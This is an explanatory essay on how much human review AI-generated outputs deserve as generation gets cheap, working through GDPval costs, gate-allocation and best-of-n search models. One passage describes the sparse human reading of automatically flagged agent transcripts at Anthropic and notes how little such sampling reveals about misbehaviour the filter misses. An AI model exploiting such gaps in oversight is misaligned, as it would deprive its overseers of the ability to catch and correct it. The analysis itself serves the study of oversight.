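# How much human review to give AI-generated outputs as generation becomes cheap

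## What is being decided when people set the amount of human review?

Human review of AI output means people checking work that an AI system has produced. Examples include an editor reading a machine-written draft, an engineer approving a code change from a coding agent, and a safety researcher reading the log of what an agent did overnight. Reviewers could spend that time on something else, so somebody has to decide how much review to do. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this decision, and their answers include checking a smaller share of the output as it grows, spending more of the working day on checking, checking almost nothing, and checking everything. These answers look contradictory largely because they refer to different quantities and assume different purposes for the checking.

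The *principal* is the person or organisation that wants the work done and pays for it, including the checking. The *agent* is the AI system that does the work, though in older economics it is usually an employee or a contractor. A *candidate* is an output the principal could use, such as a draft, a software patch or a research design. The agent generates *n* candidates and a human reviews *k* of them, at a cost of *c* per review, measured in hours or money. This cost includes the value of the work the reviewer would otherwise have done, such as an engineer's design work. An *escaped error* is a fault that reviewers miss and that later causes harm or rework.

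When people wrote every draft themselves, the number of candidates, *n*, stayed small because each one took about as much human labour as the last. That is no longer true of coding at Anthropic, where *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, that doing the work "now costs almost nothing in human time", and that human code review has become a new bottleneck. By August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time, according to Anthropic reporting quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

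Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research also estimate how much of this activity people look at. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Humans read about 50, or between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the total. The estimate covers safety monitoring on one internal platform and excludes engineers' ordinary code review, so it doesn't measure all human checking at the company. Spending one minute on each of 50 million transcripts a week would occupy more than 20,000 people working full time.

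### What one check costs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly well-documented price for checking AI work. OpenAI built this test from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, such as making spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work from the AI system and a human professional. Doing a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. Assessing the AI system's version took 109 minutes, worth $86, or about a quarter of the cost of doing the task.

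Generation is small compared with either figure. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was 90 times faster than the professional and 474 times cheaper, which works out to four and a half minutes and 76 cents per deliverable. A principal would save that much by using every output unread. Patwardhan and colleagues then asked how much of the saving remains if an expert reviews each output and redoes the task whenever the output falls short.

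Their answer is an *expected value*: the average result over many repetitions, found by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up. Write *M* for the model's time, *R* for review time, *H* for the time a human needs to do the task, and *w* for the model's win rate, the probability that an expert prefers its work to the human's. The principal always pays for generation and review, and pays for the human's work only when the model loses:

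expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 won 39% of the time, so the expected time per task is 4.5 minutes for generation, 109 for review, and 0.61 × 404 for a professional to redo the work when the model loses. The total is about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for a professional working alone. Review and rework reduce the speed-up from ninetyfold to a factor of 1.12, and the saving in money to a factor of 1.18.

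In this formula, speeding up review saves far more time than speeding up generation. If generation became free and instant, the total would fall from 360 minutes to 355. If review took half as long, the total would fall to about 305. Even a model that won every time would be only about 3.6 times faster than the unaided professional, far short of 90 times, if each output still got 109 minutes of review. Models have improved since then; OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours at 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That test differs from GDPval, but a higher success rate moves the result towards the same limit, which depends almost entirely on review time.

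The 109 minutes is an imperfect guide to how long a reviewer at work would take, because graders also had a professional's version of the same task. This gave them more to read, but also something to compare the AI system's output with. Two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, so even a review of nearly two hours can reach the wrong verdict. The standard was also high, since an output counted as a failure if the professional's was better, even where a customer would have accepted it.

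### One more try, one more check

Most of the economics of review relies on *marginal* reasoning, which compares what one more unit of review would add with what it would cost. The total benefit can mislead because a team may benefit greatly from the reviews it already does and still have no reason to add another, or it may benefit little because it stopped too early. The usual rule is to keep adding reviews as long as the next one brings in more than it costs.

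GDPval gives a clean example. If the first output fails, the expert can ask the model for another before doing the task by hand. One more try costs M + R. With probability *w* it saves the human's working time, so it is worth having when

w × H > M + R

Another try with GPT-5 saves about 158 minutes on average and takes about 114, so it is worthwhile. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of the time, a try saves 50 minutes on average and takes 110. An expert who tried GPT-4o once and then fixed its failures would have been slower than one working without it, and continuing to retry would have more than doubled the time. The break-even win rate is around 28%, and nearly all of that is due to review time.

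In this calculation, every try has the same chance of success, so if the first is worth making, so is the hundredth. Patwardhan and colleagues get their best figure for GPT-5, a factor of 1.39, by letting the number of tries run to infinity. They consider this estimate conservative, since in practice the expert would improve the instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. But the calculation can also overstate the benefit, because a task the model has failed five times is probably one of the hard ones. On a task the model cannot do at all, *w* is zero and the expert would go on reviewing failures forever. If the chance of success falls from one try to the next, the marginal benefit falls with it, and there is a definite point at which to stop. That point depends on how fast the benefit falls, and assumptions about that differ a good deal between models of review.

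### Three measures that people call "the amount of review"

A hypothetical software team has 40 hours of human time a week. In spring, its agent writes 20 patches a week, and the team checks 10 of them for an hour each. By autumn, the agent writes 200 a week, and the team checks 20, again for an hour each.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates generated (*n*) | 20 | 200 |
| Candidates reviewed (*k*) | 10 | 20 |
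| Share of candidates reviewed (*k/n*) | 50% | 10% |
| Share of effort spent on review (*λ*) | 25% | 50% |
| Review per candidate | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |

The team's total review time doubled, while review per patch fell by four fifths. Whether the team followed a rule such as "review should rise as AI output grows" therefore depends on which measure the rule refers to.

The *share of candidates reviewed* is the number checked divided by the number generated. Pistillo and colleagues estimate this share for Anthropic's transcripts. The *share of effort spent on review*, written λ, is the fraction of a fixed budget of human effort that goes to checking. In models with a *gate*, a point where work stops until a human approves it, λ is the fraction spent at the gate, and the rest can go to overseeing the whole workflow. *Review per candidate* is total review time divided by the number of candidates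 generated, including those nobody opened.

A simple identity connects the last two. If the team has *B* hours in all, then

review per candidate = λ × B / n

Since λ cannot go above 100%, a team that starts at 25% can at most quadruple its checking. If output more than quadruples, review per candidate has to fall unless the team adds people. The share of candidates reviewed does not have to fall. The same team could spend six minutes on each of the 200 patches in autumn, which would raise *k/n* to 100% and leave the other two measures unchanged. Whether 20 careful readings are better than 200 quick ones depends on what a reviewer would find in an hour but miss in six minutes, which none of the three measures shows.

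The number of candidates, *n*, is only a rough measure of the review work involved. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, compares a patent application of ten pages and three claims with one of 120 pages, fifty claims and eighty cited references. Each adds one to *n*, but the second would take an examiner much longer to review.

### What the review is for

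If the 200 candidates are 200 designs for the same experiment and the principal will run only one, review serves to choose that one. If a design goes unread, the principal risks only missing a better design than the one selected. The GDPval procedure of trying again until something passes also uses review to choose, but it stops at an output that meets a fixed standard instead of searching for the best.

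Now suppose the outputs are replies to 200 different customers, and all of them will be sent. The purpose of review here is to make the replies safe to send, and any errors in an unread reply will reach the customer. Reviewing one reply doesn't help the customer who receives another, unless the reviewer finds a fault that runs through the whole batch.

Review can also measure how good a stream of outputs is. If an agent has sorted 200,000 customer comments into complaints and praise, the principal may want to know how far to trust the totals without correcting the comments one by one. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) considers a firm with many such tasks running at once, where AI predictions are cheap but human labels are scarce. The firm doesn't know beforehand on which tasks the AI system is reliable, so it has to shift its labelling effort between them as results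 come in.

The purpose of the review also determines which candidates to look at. To choose one, a reviewer should start with the most promising. To release many safely, the reviewer should look for the most suspicious, often using a *machine score*, an automatic and imperfect estimate of quality or risk. To learn how good the candidates are in general, the simplest method is to sample at random, because a hand-picked sample gives a distorted picture of the rest.

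One set of reviews therefore rarely does all of these jobs well. The 50 or so transcripts that people read each week at Anthropic are the highest-priority cases left after automatic filtering, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Reading those cases is a sensible way to look for trouble, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often agents misbehave across the other 50 million. A low count of problems among the 50 would also be little evidence of how many the filter had missed.

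### Distributions and their tails

A *probability distribution* gives the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Its *tails* are the far ends, where the rare and extreme outcomes are. The GDPval tasks have a long upper tail when valued by the worth of a professional's time on them. The median task is worth $147, and more than three quarters of the tasks are worth less than the mean of $391. The largest is worth $32,029, about 6% of the total value of all 1,320 tasks. Someone who drew ten tasks at random would miss the largest more than 99 times in 100, and would then tend to underestimate the average.

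Candidates can differ in quality in the same lopsided way. Their *quality dispersion* is how widely they differ, and the purpose of the review determines which end of the range matters. A principal choosing one research design cares about the upper tail, since a single outstanding design can justify reading many dull ones. A principal releasing customer letters gains little from an outstanding letter and may lose a great deal from a terrible one.

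Patwardhan and colleagues collected some evidence on that lower tail by asking other experts to grade the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version. Roughly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and in another 23% the new expert thought the AI system's version was better after all. About 29% were bad or worse, including about 3% that the experts called catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, the catastrophic failures amount to just under 2% of everything it produced.

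Their savings figures leave out the cost of such mistakes, as they acknowledge. By a rough expected-value estimate, an $86 check that caught every catastrophe would pay for itself through avoided catastrophes alone if each one cost more than about $4,700. If the reviewer caught only half of them, the threshold would be about $9,400. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost that much, though a clumsy internal slide deck never will.

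## How should a reviewer's effort be divided as candidates multiply?

Even a worthwhile check can be the wrong use of a reviewer's time if the same hour would do more good elsewhere. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, a Cambridge economics working paper (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), gives a formula for this trade-off. A principal divides a fixed amount of human effort between a gate and general oversight of the workflow, and the formula gives λ, the share spent at the gate. The purpose of the review is to get one good output from several candidates.

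The setting is HLER ("human-in-the-loop economic research"), a research system that Zhu and Wang (2026) had described three months earlier in *HLER*. Its AI agents inspect a dataset, propose research questions, run the statistics and draft a paper, for $0.80 to $1.50 a run. Over 14 runs they proposed 79 questions, between five and six a run, and a researcher chose one in each run. In the later version, the work stops at three gates, where a person approves the research question, the argument for reading a correlation as cause and effect, and the decision to publish.

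### The best of several draws

In the model, each candidate's quality is a random draw from a *Fréchet distribution*, which describes quantities whose best cases are rare but very large. The probability that a candidate's quality is no higher than some level *z* is

P(quality ≤ z) = e^(−(z/θ)^(−χ))

Doubling the *scale*, θ, doubles every candidate's quality. The *shape*, χ, sets how quickly the upper tail thins out. With χ = 2, about one candidate in 100 is better than 10θ, and with χ = 4 only about one in 10,000 is. A higher χ therefore means that quality varies less among candidates.

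The best of *n* candidates is below *z* only if all of them are. Since the draws are independent, the probability of that is the single-candidate probability multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(best of n ≤ z) = e^(−n·(z/θ)^(−χ))

This is the original distribution with θ replaced by θ·n^(1/χ). On average, then, the best of *n* candidates is n^(1/χ) times as good as a single one. With χ = 2, four candidates double the expected best and a hundred multiply it by ten. Zhu and colleagues write the result as q·n^(1/χ), where *q* is a constant that contains θ. (The average is infinite if χ is 1 or less, so the model needs a χ above 1.)

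### Splitting one unit of effort

The principal has one unit of effort. A fraction λ goes to the gate and the remaining 1 − λ to general oversight, which raises quality by a factor of e^(ψ_Z·(1−λ)). Here ψ_Z measures how productive general oversight is. Having many outputs to manage also lowers quality, through what the paper calls a coordination burden:

Γ = χ·n·e^(−ψ_A·λ)

The burden grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and effort at the gate shrinks it. The gate's productivity is ψ_A. Final quality is

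Q = q·n^(1/χ) · e^(ψ_Z·(1−λ)) · e^(−Γ)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums without changing which λ is best:

ln Q = ln q + (1/χ)·ln n + ψ_Z·(1 − λ) − χ·n·e^(−ψ_A·λ)

Only the last two terms contain λ. Moving a little effort to the gate loses general oversight at a rate of ψ_Z and reduces the burden at a rate of χ·n·ψ_A·e^(−ψ_A·λ). The second rate falls as λ rises, because each bit of gate effort removes a fixed fraction of whatever burden remains. The principal should keep moving effort until the two rates are equal, which happens at

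λ* = (1/ψ_A)·ln(χ·n·ψ_A/ψ_Z)

In an example with χ = 2, ψ_A = 4, ψ_Z = 1 and four candidates, moving effort to the gate gains 32 for every 1 lost when λ = 0. That ratio falls to 4.3 at λ = 0.5 and to 1 at λ = 0.87, so the principal should stop moving effort to the gate at that point.

| Candidates (*n*) | Share of effort at the gate (λ*) | Gate effort per candidate (λ*/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
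| 2 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

With six candidates, a reviewer spends almost twice as much total effort at the gate as with one, but less than a third as much on each candidate. A typical HLER run produced roughly six candidates, but the other numbers are only illustrative because the 280-run experiment in the same paper did not record how long researchers spent at each gate.

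How λ* responds to each of the four quantities follows from the formula:

- More candidates raise it. Each doubling of *n* adds ln 2/ψ_A, or 0.17 in the example.
- A higher χ raises it by the same amount per doubling, so less dispersed output gets a larger gate share.
- More productive general oversight (a higher ψ_Z) lowers it, since the effort is worth more elsewhere.
- A more productive gate (a higher ψ_A) first raises it and then lowers it. The turning point comes where χ·n·ψ_A/ψ_Z equals e, about 2.72.

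Finally, the gate's share of effort rises and then falls as the gate becomes more effective. With one candidate and the example's other values, the share is zero at ψ_A = 0.5, peaks at 0.74 when ψ_A is about 1.4, then drops to 0.52 at ψ_A = 4 and 0.35 at ψ_A = 8. An ineffective gate isn't worth the reviewer's effort, while a very effective one needs less of it, leaving more for other work.

If χ·n·ψ_A is no larger than ψ_Z, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the principal does best with no gate. For a single candidate in the example, ψ_Z would have to be at least 8 for this to happen. Because the product grows with *n*, a gate that is pointless for one candidate can be worth having for ten.

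### How many candidates are worth having

Zhu and colleagues take the number of candidates, *n*, as given. Their paper does not derive the results that follow. These come from substituting λ* into the equation for quality and then letting the principal choose *n*.

At the best split, the burden equals ψ_Z/ψ_A whatever *n* is, because the extra gate effort exactly cancels the effect of the extra candidates. The principal pays for that with general oversight. The part of ln Q that depends on *n* becomes

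(1/χ − ψ_Z/ψ_A)·ln n

More candidates therefore raise quality only if ψ_A/ψ_Z is greater than χ. In the example the ratio is 4 and χ is 2, so quality rises, but slowly. The best of four candidates is twice as good as a single candidate before losses, but only 41% better after them. If ψ_Z were 3 instead of 1, the bracket would be negative, and a principal with four free candidates would end up 29% worse off than with one.

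This holds until λ reaches its limit of 1, at

n = ψ_Z·e^(ψ_A)/(χ·ψ_A)

or about 6.8 candidates in the example. Beyond that point no general oversight is left to give up, and the burden grows with every candidate. One more adds 1/(χ·n) to ln Q and takes away χ·e^(−ψ_A). If the ratio condition holds, quality peaks where these are equal, at

n = e^(ψ_A)/χ²

or about 14.

| Candidates | Best candidate before losses | Final quality |
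|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 14 | 3.74 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

(Both quality columns are relative to a single candidate.)

With 50 candidates the principal does worse than with one, even though the best of the 50 is seven times as good before losses. Anything from 9 to 20 candidates comes within about 4% of the peak, so a principal wouldn't need to know the parameters very precisely to get most of the benefit.

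Neither formula includes the cost of generation. Even when candidates are free, it isn't worth having more than 14, so making generation even cheaper doesn't change the peak. But making the gate more effective by raising ψ_A from 4 to 5 moves the peak from 14 candidates to 37.

### Does the burden grow with the number of candidates?

All of these limits come from the burden, and the case for it is weaker than the algebra suggests. It has a precedent in the economics of organisations, but one that fits teams better than candidates. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models managers whose total coordination cost rises in proportion to the size of their teams, because each extra worker needs some of the manager's attention. Team members contribute to a joint product, whereas candidates for a single place are alternatives. A researcher who picks one of eight research questions drops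 the other seven and never has to make them consistent with one another. The burden therefore assumes that candidates must fit together, even though the n^(1/χ) term assumes that they compete for one place.

Experiments with teams of coding agents give some idea of how the load grows when the outputs do have to fit together. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a stronger AI system led between two and sixteen weaker ones. With sixteen workers instead of two, the reports reaching the lead grew from 17,000 characters to 75,000, so eight times as many workers produced 4.4 times as much to read. Open conflicts were rare because the workers almost never wrote the same file, and their reports became less alike as the team grew. Since the lead was also an AI system, the result shows how much material there is to review but not how much human effort reviewing it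 would take.

*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) measured coordination in teams of one, two, four and eight coding agents. The tasks didn't grow with the team, so on a four-part task, half of an eight-agent team had no part of the specification to work from. The paper concludes that these cases can't support a scaling law, because above four agents, growth in coordination can't be separated from a shortage of work.

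How fast the burden grows matters enormously for the number of candidates. Suppose it is proportional to n^m, where Zhu and colleagues have m = 1. By the same steps as before, more candidates help only if ψ_A/ψ_Z is greater than m·χ, and quality then peaks at

n = (e^(ψ_A)/(m·χ²))^(1/m)

The growth in the coding agents' reports corresponds to an *m* of about 0.71, which would move the example's peak from 14 candidates to about 60. If every candidate had to be reconciled with every other, *m* would be close to 2, and adding candidates would never improve on having just one. If *m* were 0, the burden wouldn't grow with *n*, so the gate share would stay at 0.52 and quality would rise without limit.

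Zhu and colleagues also consider a more general burden that grows faster than *n*, and report that each effect on λ* keeps the same direction. This gives us more confidence about which way to shift effort, but very little guidance on how many candidates to generate.

### Where dispersion gets in

Here the principal reviews less when quality varies more. With four candidates, λ* falls from 0.97 when χ is 3 to 0.79 when χ is 1.5, where quality varies more. Many people would expect the opposite, and some models of search do have that result.

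The draws themselves don't produce this effect, because n^(1/χ) contains no λ and plays no part in the choice of split. It comes from the χ that Zhu and colleagues put in front of the burden. Without it,

λ* = (1/ψ_A)·ln(n·ψ_A/ψ_Z)

which is 0.69 for four candidates at any level of dispersion. Dividing the burden by χ instead of multiplying it would reverse the result, giving 0.42 at χ = 3 and 0.59 at χ = 1.5. The link between dispersion and review is an assumption that went into the model, so it shouldn't be quoted as a finding that came out.

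It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's discussion section, where Zhu and colleagues say that flexible AI output has longer tails in both directions and that reliability depends on cutting off the bad tail. In a Fréchet distribution, a lower χ produces more poor candidates. At χ = 1.5, about one in 180 is below a third of θ, while at χ = 3 practically none are. By that reasoning, a low χ should call for more work at the gate.

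The scale θ raises a similar problem. In the paper it stands for how familiar the task is to the AI system, and is lower for tasks unlike the training data. Because λ* does not depend on θ, strong and weak systems get the same gate share, and the gate multiplies the quality of both by the same factor. This alone does not support Zhu and colleagues' claim that human oversight is most valuable where the AI system is weakest. The claim also needs their assumption that an output must clear a quality threshold before publication. A gate can then raise a weak system's work above the threshold, while a strong system's work might have cleared it anyway.

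### Thinner tails and fallible selection

The n^(1/χ) term depends on quality having a heavy upper tail, which is only one possibility. The best of a very large number of draws follows one of three distributions, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Heavy tails lead to a Fréchet distribution, and tails that thin out faster, like those of the normal distribution, lead to a Gumbel distribution. Quality with a ceiling can lead to a Weibull distribution.

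Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found the normal kind of upper tail in actual scores. They took partial solutions that a small language model had written to a competition mathematics problem and had the model finish each one 5,000 times. A reward model, one source of machine scores, then graded the results. The middle of the score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a bell curve.

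With tails like that, extra candidates add much less. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above. Suppose average quality is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the burden and the other numbers in the example stay the same. The best number of candidates then drops from 14 to 3, and having three instead of one improves the final result by only about 8%.

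This evidence doesn't rule out the Fréchet assumption. An answer that a reward model scores slightly higher might be worth ten times as much to the principal, and mathematics answers from a small model may be a poor guide to research designs. Still, the only tail measured here is thinner than the Fréchet tail, which weakens the case for many candidates.

The same term also assumes that the best candidate is found without error and without human effort. Review at the gate reduces the burden but doesn't help to choose a candidate. The HLER case study perhaps came close to this assumption, since the agents proposed eight questions, an automatic screen ranked them, and the researcher took the top one. That question may not have been the best of the eight, however. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI-driven discovery, warns that no general formula can divide a budget between generating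 and verifying without a model of how well the candidates are ranked.

Yano and colleagues show what can go wrong when the ranking is imperfect. An AI system answers a question *n* times, and a reward model picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few answers the difference in averages dominates, and generating more helps. With many, the wrong answers get more and more chances at a freakishly high score, and eventually one of them usually wins. If the scores follow bell curves, the crossover is at roughly

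n = e^(d²/(2·s²))

where *d* is the difference between the two averages and *s* is the difference between the two standard deviations. If *d* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, the crossover comes at about seven answers. If *s* is 0.25, it comes at about 3,000. Yano and colleagues describe it as a rough scale rather than the exact best number. This limit has no connection with coordination or with how much human effort is available, so it would apply even to a principal with no burden at all.

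### If effort has a price

In Zhu and colleagues' model, the principal has one unit of effort, must use all of it, and can't hire a second reviewer. The only drawback of spending an hour at the gate is therefore the general oversight it displaces. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) instead assigns an oversight cost to each stage of a long task at which a person steps in, and looks for the schedule that minimizes the sum of quality loss and oversight cost.

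The same change to the gate model (again not one that Zhu and colleagues make) gives quite different advice. Suppose the best candidate would be worth *V* dollars without the burden, and the principal can buy *g* days of gate effort at a price of *p* a day. Leaving general oversight out, the principal wants to maximise

V·e^(−Γ) − p·g, with Γ = χ·n·e^(−ψ_A·g)

When the remaining burden is small, the best amount is approximately

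g = (1/ψ_A)·ln(χ·n·ψ_A·V/p)

The amount of review now depends on how much the work is worth. With four candidates, χ = 2, ψ_A = 4 and a reviewer who costs $800 a day, work worth $8,000 justifies about 1.4 days of review, and work worth $80,000 justifies about 2.0 days. Work worth $800 isn't worth doing, because adequate review would cost more than the result. In the original model, all three get 87% of the available effort.

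The limit on candidates also disappears. Going from four candidates to eight raises *V* from $8,000 to about $11,300 and adds roughly $210 to the review bill. The next doubling adds about $4,700 in value and roughly another $210 in review costs. As long as quality has a Fréchet tail and reviewers are available at a constant price, the principal should take every candidate the agent can produce. The peak at 14 therefore applies to a principal who can't get more reviewers, such as a single researcher with a free afternoon. A company that can hire has no such limit, at least until reviewers become scarce enough for their price to rise.

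### Dividing a fixed week among many projects

So far the candidates have competed for one place. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse the opposite case, in which every output is a separate project and each success counts. A worker has a fixed number of hours, *C*. Each project takes t₀ hours to set up, and the worker then spends *t* hours reviewing and repairing what the AI system produced. If the system gets a project right with probability *a*, and the worker fixes a wrong one with probability 1 − e^(−t), the expected number of successes is

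(1 − (1 − a)·e^(−t)) · C/(t + t₀)

More review raises the first factor, the chance that a project succeeds, and lowers the second, the number of projects that fit into the week. The best *t* satisfies

t + t₀ + 1 = e^t/(1 − a)

as long as that equation has a positive solution, and otherwise it is zero. For a 40-hour week with one hour of setup per project, the solution looks like this:

| AI system right (*a*) | Review per project (hours) | Projects | Successes | Share of effort on review |
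|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.15 | 18.6 | 12.7 | 53% |
| 25% | 0.71 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 41% |
| 40% | 0.34 | 29.9 | 17.1 | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0% |

In both Qi and Wang's model and the gate model of Zhu and colleagues, review per output falls as output grows. The share of effort spent on review falls in Qi and Wang's model but rises in the gate model, because output grows for different reasons. In Qi and Wang's model, the number of projects grows because the AI system has improved, which leaves less for a reviewer to fix. In the gate model, the number of candidates grows while the system stays as good as it was, so the extra candidates only add to the review burden.

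The bottom row should make anyone cautious about using this model where errors do harm. A system that is wrong half the time gets no review, because in the model a failed project loses only the hours spent on it. Qi and Wang call this the "Artificial General Intelligence" regime, a name that overstates what such a system can do. The boundary depends on setup time. With ten minutes of setup per project, review would stop being worthwhile once the system was right about 14% of the time, because the worker could quickly start another project.

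The model also depends on the worker knowing how good the AI system is. Qi and Wang show that overconfidence can make a better system produce worse results over some range, because people withdraw effort faster than the system improves. The table gives a sense of the loss. A worker who thinks the system is right half the time, when it is right a quarter of the time, will skip review and take on 40 projects. Ten of them will succeed, compared with 12.7 for the same worker with no useful help from AI.

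## How many candidates are worth reviewing when only one will be used?

When a principal needs only one research design, the best number to review, *k*, often depends little on the number the agent generated, *n*. As *n* grows, the share reviewed, *k/n*, falls towards zero even if the principal reviews as many designs as before.

### Accurate reviews at a fixed price

Suppose candidates are free, each review costs *c*, and a review reveals a candidate's exact value. The principal reviews *k* candidates and uses the best. Their values follow an *exponential distribution* with mean *b*, so mediocre candidates are common and better ones are increasingly rare. The probability that a candidate is worth more than *z* is e^(−z/b).

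The *k*-th review then adds b/k on average. The newest of *k* candidates is as likely as any other to be the best, so it beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/k. When it does, it beats them by *b* on average, because an exponential distribution has the same average excess above every level. Another review is worthwhile as long as b/k is at least *c*, which gives

k* = b/c

With b = $100 and c = $10, the principal should review ten.

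| Reviewed (*k*) | Expected best | Gain from the last review | Expected best minus review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $90 |
| 5 | $228 | $20 | $178 |
| 10 | $293 | $10 | $193 |
| 20 | $360 | $5 | $160 |
| 40 | $428 | $2.50 | $28 |

The formula doesn't include the number of candidates generated, so ten are worth reviewing whether the agent produces 20 (50% reviewed) or 2,000 (0.5%). A manager who read half of the 2,000 would spend $10,000 to find a candidate worth about $750.

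Doubling *b* or halving *c* raises the number of reviews to 20. Adding $1,000 to the value of every candidate doesn't change the number, because the principal gets that $1,000 whichever candidate is used. Review is worthwhile because the candidates differ in value, so more spread justifies more review, whereas in the gate model more spread lowered the share of effort at the gate. Total spending on review is k* × c, which equals *b*, so in this example it stays at $100 however cheap a review becomes.

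George Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961) applies this kind of reasoning to a buyer deciding how many sellers to ask for a price. Each extra quote lowers the expected best price by less than the one before, and a wider spread of prices makes it worth asking more sellers.

### How the tail changes the number

If quality instead follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation of $100, the principal should review only six candidates, because exceptionally good ones are rarer.

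With a Fréchet distribution, the heavy-tailed one from the gate model, the expected best of *k* candidates is m·k^(1/χ), where *m* is the average value of one. Setting the gain from another review equal to its cost gives approximately

k* = (m/(χ·c))^(χ/(χ−1))

With m = $100 and c = $10, the best number depends heavily on the shape, χ:

| Shape (χ) | Reviews (k*) | Cost of reviews | Expected best |
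|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | $30 | $132 |
| 3 | 6 | $60 | $182 |
| 2 | 25 | $250 | $500 |
| 1.5 | 296 | $2,960 | $4,440 |

A single candidate is worth $100 on average in every row, but the right number of reviews ranges from three to nearly 300. With χ = 2, halving the cost of a review from $10 to $5 raises the right number from 25 to 100, so total spending rises from $250 to $500. In *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (2001), Ely Dahan and Haim Mendelson studied the same trade-off for companies testing several product designs at once, and the shape of the tail matters in their results too.

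The tail is also the hardest part of the distribution to learn about. A principal who has read ten candidates can hardly tell whether χ is 2 or 1.5.

### Reviewing one at a time

A reviewer who commits to ten candidates will read all ten even if the third is superb. It is better to set a standard and stop at the first candidate that meets it. The best standard, *z*, is the point where the expected gain from one more review equals its cost. For the exponential distribution,

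b·e^(−z/b) = c, so z = b·ln(b/c)

In the example, *z* is $230. One candidate in ten is worth at least that much, so the reviewer still reads ten on average, but the expected result after review costs rises from $193 to $230. The reviewer stops early if a good enough candidate appears soon and otherwise keeps reading, with about a 12% chance of having to read more than 20.

If only 20 candidates exist, the reviewer sometimes runs out and has to go back to the best one reviewed. The average is 8.8 reviews with 20 candidates and ten with 2,000. A fixed batch still makes sense when several people can review at the same time and the result is needed quickly.

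In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), Martin Weitzman extended the rule to candidates that differ in review cost and range of possible values. Each candidate has its own standard, calculated from those two factors. The searcher reviews candidates in order from the highest standard to the lowest and stops once the best value found exceeds every remaining standard.

Suppose a cautious design is equally likely to be worth $100 or $60, and a daring one has a 20% chance of being worth $300 and is otherwise worth nothing. If each review costs $10, the cautious design's standard is $80 and the daring one's is $250. The reviewer should therefore start with the daring design, even though it is worth $60 on average and the cautious one $80. The reviewer can stop if the daring design is worth $300, and otherwise still has the cautious one available.

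Fish, Sen and Ziani (2025), in *Centralization vs Decentralization in Hiring and Admissions*, derive a similar standard for a professor choosing doctoral students. Each application takes effort to review, and the review gives an imperfect estimate of how well the student would do in the professor's lab. They prove that the standard and the number of applications worth reading both fall when review takes more effort and rise when students vary more. Once the pool is large enough, the number read depends on how many places the professor has to fill, not on how many people applied.

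Their formula gives the following numbers when quality follows a bell curve:

| Spread of quality | Cost per review | Reviewer's error | Reviews per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | None | 5.4 |
| $100 | $20 | None | 3.2 |
| $200 | $10 | None | 9.6 |
| $100 | $10 | $100 | 4.2 |

(Spread and error are standard deviations.)

In the last row, the reviewer's errors vary as much as the students do, and the expected gain per place after review costs falls from about $90 to $50. A principal with a less accurate reviewer does better to buy fewer reviews, not more, because each one is worth less.

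### When any usable draft will do

Some work only has to be good enough. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, asked when propagandists would save money by having a language model write social media posts for a person to approve. A writer earns *w* an hour and produces *L* posts an hour. Reviewing a post is α times as fast as writing one, each draft costs *IC* to generate, and a fraction *p* of drafts are usable. Generating and reviewing is cheaper than writing when

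(w/(α·L) + IC) / p < w/L

Since *IC* is tiny, this condition is roughly α > 1/p, meaning the speed-up from reviewing instead of writing has to exceed the number of drafts needed to find a usable one.

Musser estimates, mostly from reporting on Russian operations, that a handwritten post costs 44 cents on average and a generated draft costs about one cent. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, checking a draft costs about nine cents. An approved post then costs 39 cents in all if a quarter of drafts are usable, slightly less than a handwritten one, but 49 cents if only a fifth are usable.

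There was little evidence on α, so Musser tried values from 2 to 10 and found that savings begin when roughly 25% of outputs are usable. Savings reach 70% with a highly reliable model. GDPval's break-even win rate of about 28% follows from the same rule.

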